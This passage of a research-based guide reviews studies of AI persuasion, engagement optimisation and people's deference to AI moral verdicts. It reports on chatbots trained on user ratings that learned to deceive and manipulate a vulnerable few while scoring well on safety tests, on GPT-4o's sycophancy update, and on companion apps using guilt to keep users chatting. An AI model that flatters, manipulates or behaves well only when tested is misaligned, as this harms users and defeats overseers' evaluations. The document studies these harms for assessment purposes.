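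In a fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 professional canvassers asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for years. The AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person compared with the control group, and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence.

### What disappeared at human speed

The second experiment also included an AI that had to write like a debater. It waited about 92 seconds and wrote about 55 words, while the unrestricted AI answered in under a second with 294 words on average. The difference between the restricted AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with an uncertainty interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

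The restriction cost the AI 4.2 points. Across the first two experiments, the unrestricted AI had moved people 13.9 points further than the control conversation did, so the share of its effect that disappeared is

4.2 ÷ 13.9 ≈ 0.30,

or about 30%. The interval around the 4.2 runs from 2.8 to 5.5, which puts the share somewhere between 20% and 40%. Roughly 70% of the AI's effect needed no superhuman speed or length.

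This figure depends on the choice of human. The researchers copied the pace of elite debaters, whom few people ever argue with. In the comparison with random members of the public, the AI moved people by about 12.9 points and the humans moved them by 4.7, so the AI's lead of 8.2 points makes up 64% of its effect. A judge who wants to know how far people would have moved without AI should instead compare it with the people they would otherwise have talked to, mostly friends, relatives and colleagues. They know less about policy than a champion debater, but people trust them. Hackenburg and colleagues tested only strangers, and they say that the AI's lead may not extend to persuaders whom the listener already trusts.

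The 30% figure is also based on the assumption that the restriction changed only the delivery, but the restriction cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12, so it changed the content too. The match was also incomplete. People kept talking to the restricted AI for 6.4 turns on average but to the coached debaters for only 4.7, so the AI wrote about 350 words per conversation and the debaters about 280.

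Like most persuasion experiments, the contest measured attitudes after a single conversation, so multiplying a ten-year shift in a population's values by 0.3 would not show how much of the shift only AI could have caused.

### A tie does not clear the AI

An AI that persuades people no more than humans do may still be manipulating them, because humans manipulate people too. In the quiz, human persuaders who argued for wrong answers lowered accuracy from 70.2% to 62.4%. Claude lowered it to 55.1%, but even if it had only matched the humans, it would have matched people who were paid to mislead. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, a misleading AI-written article swayed people's reasoning equally whether they thought a human or an AI had written it, which doesn't make its influence legitimate.

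How reassuring a tie is therefore depends on the human in the comparison. If an assistant moves people as far as a friend who gives honest advice does, that is some evidence in its favour, but if it moves them as far as a salesman on commission does, it is about as worrying as the salesman. Researchers tend to choose skilled persuaders, which makes sense for a hard test of ability. A test of legitimacy needs a human whose conduct people would accept even when they disagree with the advice.

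Persuaders can achieve equal effects in different ways. Coaching added about 1.6 checkable claims to the debaters' conversations, a rise of 54%, which implies that they made four or five in total. The restricted AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive. Across the whole contest, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, but the debaters evidently had some other skill that compensated for making fewer. Perhaps they chose their points better or listened better. Comparing only the size of the effects misses this difference, which matters to a judge who cares how people came to change their minds.

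### A lead does not convict it

An AI may be more persuasive than people simply because it gives listeners more information. When a specialist changes a patient's mind after a general practitioner has failed to, we don't usually suspect trickery. The contest offers some support for this explanation. Listeners rated the restricted AI lower than the unrestricted one on every quality except seeming human. The largest drops, nearly 12 points each, were in the strength of its arguments and how much listeners had learned from it. The drops for feeling understood and for enjoyment were roughly half as large. Slowing the AI down mostly reduced how much information it gave, or at least how much it seemed to give.

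That impression is a poor guide, because here too the accuracy of a persuader's claims had almost no bearing on whether people felt that their partner had "lied or made things up" (a correlation of 0.05). Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. The same lead of 4 or 5 points could therefore come from a well-informed adviser or from a fluent but careless one, and the only way to tell which is to check the claims.

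The quiz gives more reason for suspicion, since Claude's lead over humans was about three times as large when it argued for the wrong answer. Better information can't explain why an adviser is especially good at misleading people. But part of the gap arises because quiz takers already followed honest humans to the right answer 85% of the time, which left Claude little room to do better, whereas they followed dishonest humans only 35% of the time.

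A judge who finds that AI moved people further than humans would have should check whether its claims were accurate and fairly chosen from both sides. If they were, the extra shift is probably what people gain from a well-read adviser. If not, people had no good reason to move that far.

### Is it fair to win by volume?

The unrestricted AI made 37 claims in 14 minutes, or one every 23 seconds. If checking a claim takes two minutes, which is optimistic for most claims about policy, a listener would need about an hour and a quarter to check them all, but less than ten minutes to check a coached debater's claims. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, separates persuasion from manipulation by saying that persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject. Each of the AI's reasons fits that description on its own, but no one could inspect them all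 in 14 minutes, so accepting them becomes a matter of trust.

Still, people often take in more than they can check, mostly without harm. Textbook readers rely on editors, reviewers and rival authors to check the book, and because everyone gets the same book, its author risks public embarrassment over any mistake. A private conversation has none of these protections. The objection to volume therefore applies to material that nobody checks, and letting independent researchers examine samples of conversations would answer much of it.

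Speed is a separate worry, because someone busy reading 300 words has little chance to think of an objection. Hackenburg and colleagues find some evidence against this worry. Opinions that people form without much thought tend to fade sooner, so if speed had kept people from thinking, the AI's effect should have faded faster than the humans' did. Five to ten months later, nearly all of both effects had gone, but 14% of the AI's effect remained (1.9 of 12.9 points), compared with 5% of the human persuaders' (0.4 of 7.3 points).

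The restricted AI was both slower and briefer, so its results can't show whether speed or the amount of information caused the shift. A better test would present the same 37 claims in a rapid chat, in a chat with pauses, and on a printed page that people could keep for a day before answering. If the shift shrank as people got more time, speed had kept them from using their judgement. If it held, the amount of information had caused the shift, and people who had a day to look for flaws in it had found none that mattered to them.

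### One conversation and millions

Some readers think the contest exaggerates what AI can do outside the laboratory. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, calls the set-ups contrived, points out that the donations were fractions of a pound, and guesses that AI's broad persuasive ability falls between an average person's and an average professional's. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency had access to superhuman persuasion, there should be signs of it working in the world, and finds none.

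These are good reasons not to predict a large shift from a 14-minute chat. They matter less to a judge who has soundly established that AI shifted the population's values and is asking whether human influence would have done the same.

For that question, a one-to-one match leaves out scale. The professional canvassers in the contest had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers, and their firm signed up 22,583 donors for Save the Children over seven years. A popular assistant can hold 10,000 conversations in a few minutes, with the same leaning in each. The human equivalent is a large group of canvassers working from one script, as in some election campaigns and missionary movements. People who have no complaint about any single canvasser still want to know who wrote the script and whether the other side has canvassers too. A tie between one AI and one debater doesn't answer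 those questions, because the harm, if there is any, comes from losing the mix of persuaders whose different leanings cancel out.

Researchers could compare the spread of people's changes as well as the average. In the dilemma study, which found a shift towards personal success, the only comparison group read a text instead of talking with an AI. Researchers could add one group that talks the dilemma over with a human stranger, and another whose human partner secretly passes on the AI's replies word for word. If the secret relay shifts people's values in the same way as the AI, then knowing that the partner is an AI makes no difference. Strangers who speak for themselves might well move each person as far as the AI does, but some would push towards ambition and others towards family, so the group's average would hardly change. Comparing only how far individuals moved would then show no difference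 between the AI and the strangers, even though only the AI had shifted the group as a whole.

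## Check whether the system was rewarded for holding attention or pleasing users

A system can shift people's values even when nobody has given it a position to argue. One way is engagement optimisation, which means training or selecting a system for the attention, return visits or approval it gets from users. This process tries many things and keeps whatever works. If people become easier to engage or please once their values change, it will favour changing them, even if nobody at the company wants or notices the change.

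### Why training for attention can change people

Researchers first worked this out for recommender systems, which choose what a video app or social network shows next. These systems traditionally picked whatever a user was likely to want at that moment. Companies have increasingly turned to reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and repeats those that earn more reward, because it lets them optimise engagement over a longer period. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, pointed out that a system trained this way earns more reward by making users' preferences easier to satisfy. Some tastes may have more content available, for example, and people with strong tastes may engage more than people with mild ones. The usual measures of success ignore changes in taste, so a system could change all of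 a user's tastes and still score well if the user kept clicking.

Carroll and colleagues tried this on a thousand simulated users who began with similar tastes. They designed the simulation so that users with certain other tastes were more predictable, and so easier to engage. A recommender that looked only one step ahead pushed users somewhat towards those tastes, while one trained for long-run engagement drove them strongly into one small region of possible tastes. The long-run system earned 7.49 units of engagement, against 5.71 for the one-step system. But by the users' original tastes, its recommendations scored −0.08, against 1.99 for the one-step system. When the researchers also rewarded the long-run system for serving the original tastes, and the tastes users would have developed if they had seen random content, its engagement fell to 5.28 and its score by original tastes rose to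 6.21.

The simulation was set up so that shifting users' tastes would help the system hold their attention. It shows only that aiming to hold attention can be enough to produce harmful shifts. According to the paper, nobody had yet measured how often such shifts happen in practice.

### A month of videos

Suppose a man likes clips about family life and watches them on a video app for 10 minutes a day. Serving that taste for 30 days earns the app 10 × 30 = 300 minutes. The app could instead show him people who left home and built a new life abroad. He finds these clips dull at first and watches for only 6 minutes a day, but after five days he has acquired the taste, and he watches for 14 minutes a day for the other 25 days:

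6 × 5 + 14 × 25 = 380 minutes.

A system trained to maximise minutes over the month will therefore change him, even if its makers have no opinion about families.

Before the change, the man would have valued the later clips at only 4 a day. By that standard, the month in which the app changed him is worth 6 × 5 + 4 × 25 = 130, far less than 300. But his opinion of the old clips may also have changed. If he now values them at 5 a day, a month of nothing else would be worth 150 to him, and he would be glad the app introduced him to something better. Whoever does the calculation has to choose whether to use his values from before or after the change.

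Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put this choice into mathematical form. The standard model of an AI's decisions scores every outcome by one fixed reward function, but in their model the person's reward function can change, including through the AI's own actions. They compared eight ways of deciding which of the person's reward functions should count and found that each either encourages questionable influence or is so cautious that it often allows the AI to do nothing. Five of the eight are easy to apply to the man and his videos.

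| Whose values count | Which month scores higher | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The man as he is on each day | Changed, 380 to 300 | Rewards making people easier to please |
| The man at the end of the month | Changed, at least 350 to 150 | Ignores what he wanted before |
| The man at the start of the month | Unchanged, 300 to 130 | Blocks changes he might have come to welcome |
| The man as he would have become without the app | Depends on how his tastes would have developed | Has to be estimated, and rules out helping him improve on it |
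| All of these men, each with a veto | Unchanged | Often permits nothing |

Favoring a person's earlier values can also go wrong. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose great ambition is to be a poet but who would hate being one. An assistant that served only his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became.

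The arithmetic also can't show whether a change was good. If the clips about emigrants were instead piano lessons, which bore the man for five days and then delight him, every number could stay the same, but most people would approve. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about an example in which an AI turns someone into a conspiracy theorist, noting that the influence can seem desirable in a different story with identical mathematics. The calculation identifies when training rewards a system for changing someone. The earlier self's low score is a reason to look closely at such a change, but it isn't enough to show that the change was bad.

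Rewarding systems only for short-term results can prevent some harmful influence but encourage other kinds. In the example, the two plans are level after ten days, at 100 minutes each, so a system rewarded for a single week would leave the man alone. But clickbait gets clicks immediately and loses users' trust later, and only a system rewarded over a longer period would take that loss into account. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

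### From clicks to ratings

Chatbot developers can train on user ratings as well as on time spent chatting. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The chatbot had already had safety training and at first behaved well in almost every setting. Within a few rounds, it encouraged harmful plans when users wanted encouragement, agreed with political views however extreme, and told users that failed bookings had gone through.

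In one setting, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from hints the researchers supplied about their character, and it behaved normally with most of the others. It often scored no worse on standard tests for flattery and toxic language than it had before training. Mixing in more safety training improved its test scores but hardly improved its behaviour. Using another AI to filter the training conversations worked better, though it sometimes left the chatbot with subtler ways of manipulating people.

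These users were simulated, and the researchers chose what the users would reward. Still, the result is another reason not to judge a system by its average effect on users, since a small average shift can hide a large change in a few people.

### What happened in real products

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release because it flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers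 felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. It released the update because of the favourable results, a decision it later called wrong.

The trial was unlikely to catch the fault because it measured users' approval, and pursuing that approval had helped cause the fault. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people soon tire of. It would probably help less with changes in values, because people can be satisfied with the change, as the man with the videos is by the end of the month.

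Flattery extends beyond one update. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 leading models in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) and published a fuller version with an additional experiment in *Science* (2026). The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. When a forum's community had judged a poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

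In the experiment closest to ordinary use, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering chatbot. Those who talked to the flattering one rated themselves about 25% higher on being in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in two experiments with imagined conflicts. They did not change significantly with whether the reply sounded warm or mechanical, or whether people thought a human had written it. People also rated the flattering replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to return to it. A developer who optimised for ratings or return visits would therefore tend to choose the flattering one. Ratings from real use fit this pattern, as Claude users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations that Sharma and colleagues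 had flagged as potentially disempowering.

These experiments compared flattery with replies that did not flatter, so some of the gap may exist because criticism made people more apologetic. They also measured judgements about only one quarrel, straight after the conversation. But they suggest how a product that pleases users could shift a population's values. Cheng and colleagues found that the flattering chatbot mentioned the other person in the conflict less often. Someone who hears after every family argument that they were right, with little said about anyone else, might come to rank their own wishes higher, though nobody has yet followed people long enough to find out.

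Companion apps, which offer users an AI friend or partner, try to hold attention more directly. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, had GPT-4o play the user in 1,200 short conversations on six apps and then say goodbye. On five of the apps, 37% of the replies to these goodbyes put emotional pressure on the user to stay, from 13.5% on one app to 59% on another. The replies used guilt, hints of something the user would miss, or suggestions that the user could not leave. The sixth app, which focuses on mental wellness, never did this. It had no advertising or paid extras at the time, and its operator is a public benefit corporation, a company with a social purpose written into its legal form. The audit can't show whether designers scripted the pressure, training for engagement produced it, or the AI was imitating clingy characters from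 fiction.

De Freitas and colleagues then had 1,161 people chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye. After an ordinary farewell, people stayed for another 16 seconds on average. After a reply that hinted at something left unsaid, they stayed for 98 seconds, and every other kind of pressure also kept them longer. Enjoyment did not explain the extra time. Curiosity did in some cases, and anger led people to write more, often to argue with the chatbot. The researchers also read 250 conversations that had continued after the chatbot pressured someone to stay, and in 75% of them the person had repeated their wish to leave. Time spent may therefore reflect annoyance as well as interest, and the 14 minutes a day in the toy example need not mean that the man likes what he is watching. In another of their experiments, pressure also made people more inclined to quit the app, so a developer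 who looked further ahead might stop using this tactic.

Google DeepMind tested how one of its own models, Gemini 3 Pro, behaves when given a hidden goal of changing people's minds. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The goals included winning support for a policy and steering people towards one of two invented investment funds or food supplements. In one version, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In another, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive. A third group read one-sided cards instead of talking to an AI.

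In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when the researchers asked for such tactics, and 8.8% did when they gave it only the goal. Both versions changed people's views on policy more than the cards did, with no significant difference between them. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, and disparaging other groups with more. A judge therefore can't infer a system's effect on people from the number of manipulative replies, or rule out manipulation because the effect was small. The model was most effective on investments and least effective on supplements. Indian participants responded differently from British and American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a good result in one country doesn't clear a system in another.

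Akbulut and colleagues gave the model its goal through instructions in a single conversation, so their studies do not show what months of training for engagement would do. They also left companionship and romance for future work.

### Seeking attention is not an offence

Entertainers have always tried to hold an audience. Globo needed viewers for its novelas, and a novelist who ends a chapter on a cliffhanger wants readers to turn the page. People also return to things because they are useful. A good doctor has loyal patients, and a translation app that nobody opened twice would probably be bad. Ratings are informative too. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

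Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, goes further and argues that chatbots should learn what each user wants, partly from engagement and from the edits people make. She argues that developers who train on averaged preferences serve an imaginary average user and impose the majority's norms on everyone else, and that learning each person's preferences respects their right to define their own values. Gârbacea accepts that this could lock people into their existing values or help a system manipulate them, but thinks developers can manage those risks by setting limits that apply to everyone.

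Much of this is right, so the use of engagement signals is weak evidence on its own. Almost any commercial product would fail a test that treated every attempt to win an audience as illegitimate. But a novelist writes one ending for all readers and can't find the 2% whom a different ending would harm, while a system that learns from each user's responses might find them. Return visits are also ambiguous, since a patient may come back to a doctor because the treatment worked or because the doctor keeps the patient worried. Visit counts can't distinguish these cases, so the judge needs evidence about what happened to the people who returned.

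### What to ask the developer for

The judge should ask which signals the developer used in training, how much weight each had, and over what period the developer measured success. An assurance that the company does not optimise for engagement is not enough, because a signal based on ratings can favour flattery without measuring time spent. Companies can describe their signals in some detail, as OpenAI did, although it gave no weights. The judge should also ask whether the system remembers individual users, since memory might let it adapt to one person's weaknesses over months.

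Product metrics matter even if none were used in training. A company that tries twenty versions and releases the one with the most return visits has optimised for return visits, whatever signals it trained on. The judge should therefore see the results that decided each release, the versions the company rejected, and any objections from testers. In OpenAI's case, the testers' unease was better evidence than the metrics, but the company gave the metrics more weight.

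Comparisons before and after an update can then link the incentive to the shift. The six-month experiment suggested earlier, which compares versions of an assistant, could test this link more reliably if the developer supplied a version that it had neither trained nor selected for ratings and return visits. Carroll and colleagues' simulation similarly used random content to estimate how people would have changed anyway. Suppose that after six months users of the normal system have moved 5 points from loyalty towards personal freedom, and users of the other version have moved 2. The rewards for attention and approval then account for about 3 of the 5 points. The remaining 2 could come from AI use of any kind or from changes in the wider society. The developer should report results for groups such as heavy users and isolated people as well as the average, in case the system treats a small minority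 differently. Participants should also say at the start how they would feel about changing in either direction, because they can't answer later from the values they started with.

Some developers will refuse to share their reward signals, rejected versions and private trial results. Refusal doesn't prove that a company optimised for engagement, because it may have trade secrets or users' privacy to protect. Outsiders can still learn a good deal by examining a system's replies, as Cheng and colleagues did with 11 models and De Freitas and colleagues did with six apps, but they can't recover the withheld records. If the developer won't show these even to an independent auditor bound to secrecy, the judge should give no weight to any defence that rests on them, such as a claim that the shift was an unforeseeable accident. The judge should record the question of engagement optimisation as unanswered,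 with the reason, and should not count the missing evidence in the system's favour.

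## Measure how far people defer to the AI's judgment

Outsiders can test how readily people adopt an AI assistant's judgements even if its developer keeps its records secret. People defer to an AI when they adopt a judgement because the AI made it, without weighing the reasons themselves. Suppose two brothers have both come to think that grown children owe their parents less than they once believed. The older brother can explain why and answer his aunt's objections. The younger one thinks so because his assistant told him. Then an update makes the assistant lean towards family duty. The older brother reads its new arguments and keeps his view unless they are better than his own. The younger one changes his mind, and will change it back if the next update reverses the assistant's position.

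A survey of values would show no difference between the brothers until the update. But anyone with a good argument can change the older brother's values, while the company that trains the assistant can change the younger brother's without giving him any argument. This is the argument for treating rising deference as the mark of disempowerment. If more people become like the younger brother, a population's values come to depend on decisions inside a few companies, including decisions that nobody there thinks of as moral.

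### When deferring is reasonable

Everyone has to defer to others sometimes, so deference isn't a fault in itself. The philosopher Joseph Raz, who described an autonomous person as part author of their own life, argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an authority is normally legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directions than by judging each case themselves. A patient who wants to get well, for example, is more likely to do so by taking the dose her doctor prescribes than by working out her own. Raz added that the doctor's word should replace her own weighing of the question. If she treats it as one more consideration, she will sometimes overrule the doctor, usually wrongly.

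Linda Zagzebski's *Epistemic Authority* (2012) applies this idea to belief. If I judge conscientiously that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what someone else believes than by working it out myself, I should adopt their belief and let it replace my own reasons. On this account, the younger brother may have done what a careful thinker would do, provided he had good grounds for thinking that his assistant judges better than he does.

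Many philosophers are uneasy about extending this to morality. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills discusses someone who believes that eating meat is wrong only because a reliable friend said so. Hills accepts that this person may know that it is wrong, but argues that they lack moral understanding, which includes being able to explain in their own words why it is wrong and to reach the right conclusion about a similar case. People without this understanding can do the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right. Hills doesn't object to people asking for moral advice, as long as they weigh it up.

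Her argument is weaker when people have good reason to distrust themselves. A man who knows that anger distorts his view of his former wife may do well to let a calm friend tell him what he owes her. But Raz himself made an exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. Choosing whom to marry is probably one of them. Whether to put family loyalty before personal freedom seems to be another, so deference on that question needs a stronger defence than deference about a dose of medicine.

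An AI adviser would also have to meet Raz's condition, and nobody can score its moral verdicts the way they can score a doctor's diagnoses. Those verdicts must at least be consistent. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the verdicts of four models mostly survived superficial changes to a story but were highly sensitive to whose point of view it was told from. A husband and wife who each describe the same quarrel could therefore both be told they were right, and if both defer, each will be surer of it.

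### The reversal test

To measure how many people follow a verdict, researchers can give different people opposite ones. They choose an act that people disagree about, such as moving abroad while a parent is ill, and randomly assign 500 people to each of two assistants. The assistants are identical except that one says the act is permissible and the other says it is not. Suppose 70% of the first group then call the act permissible, and 40% of the second group do. The 30-point gap means that about 30% of people followed the verdict. Whatever they heard, another 40% would have called the act permissible and the remaining 30% would have called it wrong. With groups of this size, the 95% confidence interval for the share who followed the verdict is about 24% to 36%.

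This calculation assumes that nobody reacts against the assistant, but some people may take a machine's approval as a reason to disapprove. They would call the act permissible only in the second group, so what the test measures is

followers − contrarians = 70% − 40% = 30%.

The same results could come from 5% contrarians and 35% followers or, at the extreme, from 30% contrarians and 60% followers. The gap is therefore the smallest share of followers that fits the results.

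Following a verdict isn't always deference either. If the assistants give reasons, people may find them convincing, so at least two groups should hear verdicts without reasons. Even then, a verdict can prompt someone to think again and find their own reasons. Researchers could check for this by having the assistant reverse its verdict a month later without giving a new reason. People who had thought the question through should mostly keep their view, and people who had deferred should switch to the new verdict.

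### Experiments with opposite advice

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, ran an early version of this test. Two weeks after ChatGPT's release, they asked it in various wordings whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some answers favored the sacrifice and others opposed it, and the researchers kept three of each. They showed each of 1,851 Americans one of these answers and a dilemma about a runaway trolley that will kill five people. In one version, someone can divert the trolley to a track where it will kill one person. In the other, someone can stop it by pushing a large stranger off a bridge.

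The advice changed people's judgements in both dilemmas, and in the bridge dilemma it reversed the majority view. It was almost as effective when people knew it came from a chatbot as when the researchers attributed it to a moral adviser. Afterwards, 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgement without the advice, but only 67% thought others would have. Yet the judgements people said they would have made on their own differed according to which advice they had read. Because the researchers had assigned the advice at random, participants evidently could not discount its influence.

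Krügel and colleagues analysed only the 767 people who correctly identified both the adviser and the advice. That makes sense for studying people who took in the advice, but the effect on everyone who saw it may well have been smaller. ChatGPT also gave arguments, which the researchers call well phrased but not particularly deep, so the experiment can't separate deference from persuasion. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) followed up with 1,925 people in two studies. ChatGPT's advice again influenced decisions much as an expert's did, though not all of them, and those based on negative emotions were especially resistant. People who were more afraid of being wrong were more likely to follow advice from either source. This was unrelated to how much they trusted AI.

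A later experiment, reported in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026), separated verdicts from reasons. It gave 165 people 18 moral dilemmas. On 12 of them, one group heard a synthetic voice, supposedly an AI, choose an answer that most people reject. Another group heard the same answers with a sentence or two of philosophical justification. A third heard the answers from six actors posing as fellow participants on a video call. Bare verdicts moved people much less than justified ones, by 0.8 standard deviations, and justified ones moved them about as far as the actors did. In interviews, people who had heard bare verdicts described the AI as a soulless machine or guessed that it needed more training.

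People in this experiment evidently didn't just obey the AI, but the justifications it gave them were thin. One was that an option "preserves more lives", which anyone could see from the dilemma. A participant who had heard justifications agreed that the AI knew more about morality than they did, and also felt that the decision was entirely their own. So a short reason may work partly as a sign of expertise, and people who defer because of it may sincerely believe that an argument convinced them. People pretended to agree with the human actors but not with the AI. In the human group, more than half of the answers people gave aloud contradicted what they wrote down privately, compared with 2.6% in the group that heard the AI's justifications.

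Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, tested whether an assistant's influence on moral judgment lasts after the conversations end. They built two versions of GPT-4o, one that reasoned from moral rules and one from overall consequences. Each of 124 people discussed 20 dilemmas with one version. The two groups started out alike, but afterwards they differed by about 0.9 standard deviations in their attachment to rules and nearly 1 in their concern for consequences. When they judged the dilemmas alone two weeks later, the gaps were still about 0.5 and 0.7.

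Like the older brother, these people still held their views after the conversation ended. But no assistant had argued the other side in the meantime, and people may have remembered their earlier answers, because the dilemmas were the same. In a second experiment, Lyu and colleagues also asked 274 Americans about 11 proposed policies, such as legalising euthanasia and compulsory military service. The assistant that argued from rules had not discussed any of these policies, but it appears to have lowered support for them by strengthening people's attachment to rules. The other assistant had no such effect. This finding depends on a statistical analysis of how the influence travelled, a kind of analysis that Imai and his co-authors warn about. If the finding is right, people can change their minds on a question without ever asking the AI about it, and a reversal test on that question alone would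 miss the cause.

The chatbot used by Teng and colleagues also pushed people in both directions, arguing for leniency on acts a person had first rated as serious and for strictness on acts they had rated as minor. The study was not a reversal test, because the ratings the chatbot pushed down had started higher than the ratings it pushed up.

Other studies found more resistance. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, participants often questioned a robot adviser's moral authority, and none mentioned following it blindly. Those who agreed with it gave their own reasons. In *A moral Turing test*, people agreed more with moral justifications they believed came from humans, regardless of who had written them. The military participants may have underestimated the robot's influence, since most of the people ChatGPT influenced in the trolley experiment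 also thought they had decided for themselves.

### What people say about trusting AI on moral questions

Opinion polls give little sign of widespread deference. In spring, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 Americans how much they trusted AI to make ethical decisions. 23% said a great deal or a fair amount, and 64% said not much or not at all. In July, 11% trusted AI to make ethical decisions and 73% did not, according to YouGov's *Plus polling on AI, military spending, nuclear energy, and nuclear weapons*. The two polls seem to have offered different answer options, so they don't show that trust fell. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), about 20% of Americans said that generative AI can tell right from wrong.

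But people who say they would rather ask a human may change their minds once they see the AI's advice. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) used dilemmas from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* advice column. Of the people who saw only the dilemmas, 72.6% said they would prefer a human expert's advice to an AI's. Among people who also read the columnist's advice and GPT-4's, 53.2% preferred the columnist's when the advice was labeled and 46.3% when it wasn't. Part of the drop may come from the change of question, because the first group said whom they would like to ask and the others said which advice was more useful. In a smaller study, participants, including 17 scholars and clergy, rated the two kinds of advice about equally useful overall. These results are a good reason to consult an AI, and Hills could agree,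 but they aren't enough to justify letting the AI's verdict replace one's own thinking.

Surveys about AI use are also easy to misread. The Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports that more than a quarter of Americans had acted on an AI answer in the past week without checking it. Rainie and Anderson's *Human Purpose in Peril* (2026) reports that 39% of chatbot users felt they were growing too dependent on chatbots for answers instead of thinking for themselves. Neither question was about morality, and accepting an unchecked answer about something like a train time is usually harmless.

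The Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 10% of American adults use chatbots for emotional support or advice. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) found that 27% use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes, and that 53% of those users, or about 14% of all adults, ask it how to handle difficult situations with other people. A rise in these shares would mean that more people ask AI for advice, but it wouldn't establish that people defer to AI more, because someone who asks an assistant about every family argument may still reject half of what it says.

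### Deference in 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of deference in 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025, using a tool that lets researchers study patterns without reading individual conversations. A small AI model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical requests, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for their potential to lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. It also rated four conditions that might make such harm more likely, including dependence on the AI and treating it as an authority. Finally, it grouped and summarised similar conversations.

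Sharma and colleagues measured the potential for disempowerment because a transcript seldom reveals a person's real values. They give the example of a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicines and much of what the patient knows about their own illness. Every doctor therefore has the potential to disempower patients, but actually does so only by acting against what the patient considers their own interests. On this view, deference is not disempowering in itself. Sharma and colleagues note that adults sometimes willingly give up authority in a relationship, and they worry more when people do so without informed consent or safeguards.

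The table combines their figures with those Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published in its summary of the study. The last column counts conversations in which people showed signs that the harm had happened, such as expressing regret.

| Potential for | Moderate | Severe | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | about 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 (0.076%) | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements not the person's own | about 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | none detected |
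| Actions out of line with the person's values | about 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

Severe cases are rare, but at 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% would come to about 76,000 daily. Rates also differ widely by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential of at least one kind, compared with less than 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all use. Anthropic's summary gives about 9.5% for relationships and does not explain the discrepancy.

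The middle row comes closest to measuring moral deference, because conversations there were rated on how far the person handed moral questions over to the AI. Moderate meant regularly asking it to settle right and wrong, and severe meant doing so systematically, for example by saying they trusted only its ethical guidance. About 1 in 190 conversations, or 7,883, reached one of these levels. If they were spread evenly, a person who talked to Claude once a day would have about two a year, but they probably cluster among fewer people. Most often, people wanted a verdict on the character of someone they knew, and Claude supplied labels such as "toxic" or "narcissistic". People nearly always asked for the verdict themselves and rarely disputed it. Anthropic concludes that users handed over their judgement voluntarily and that Claude went along with it.

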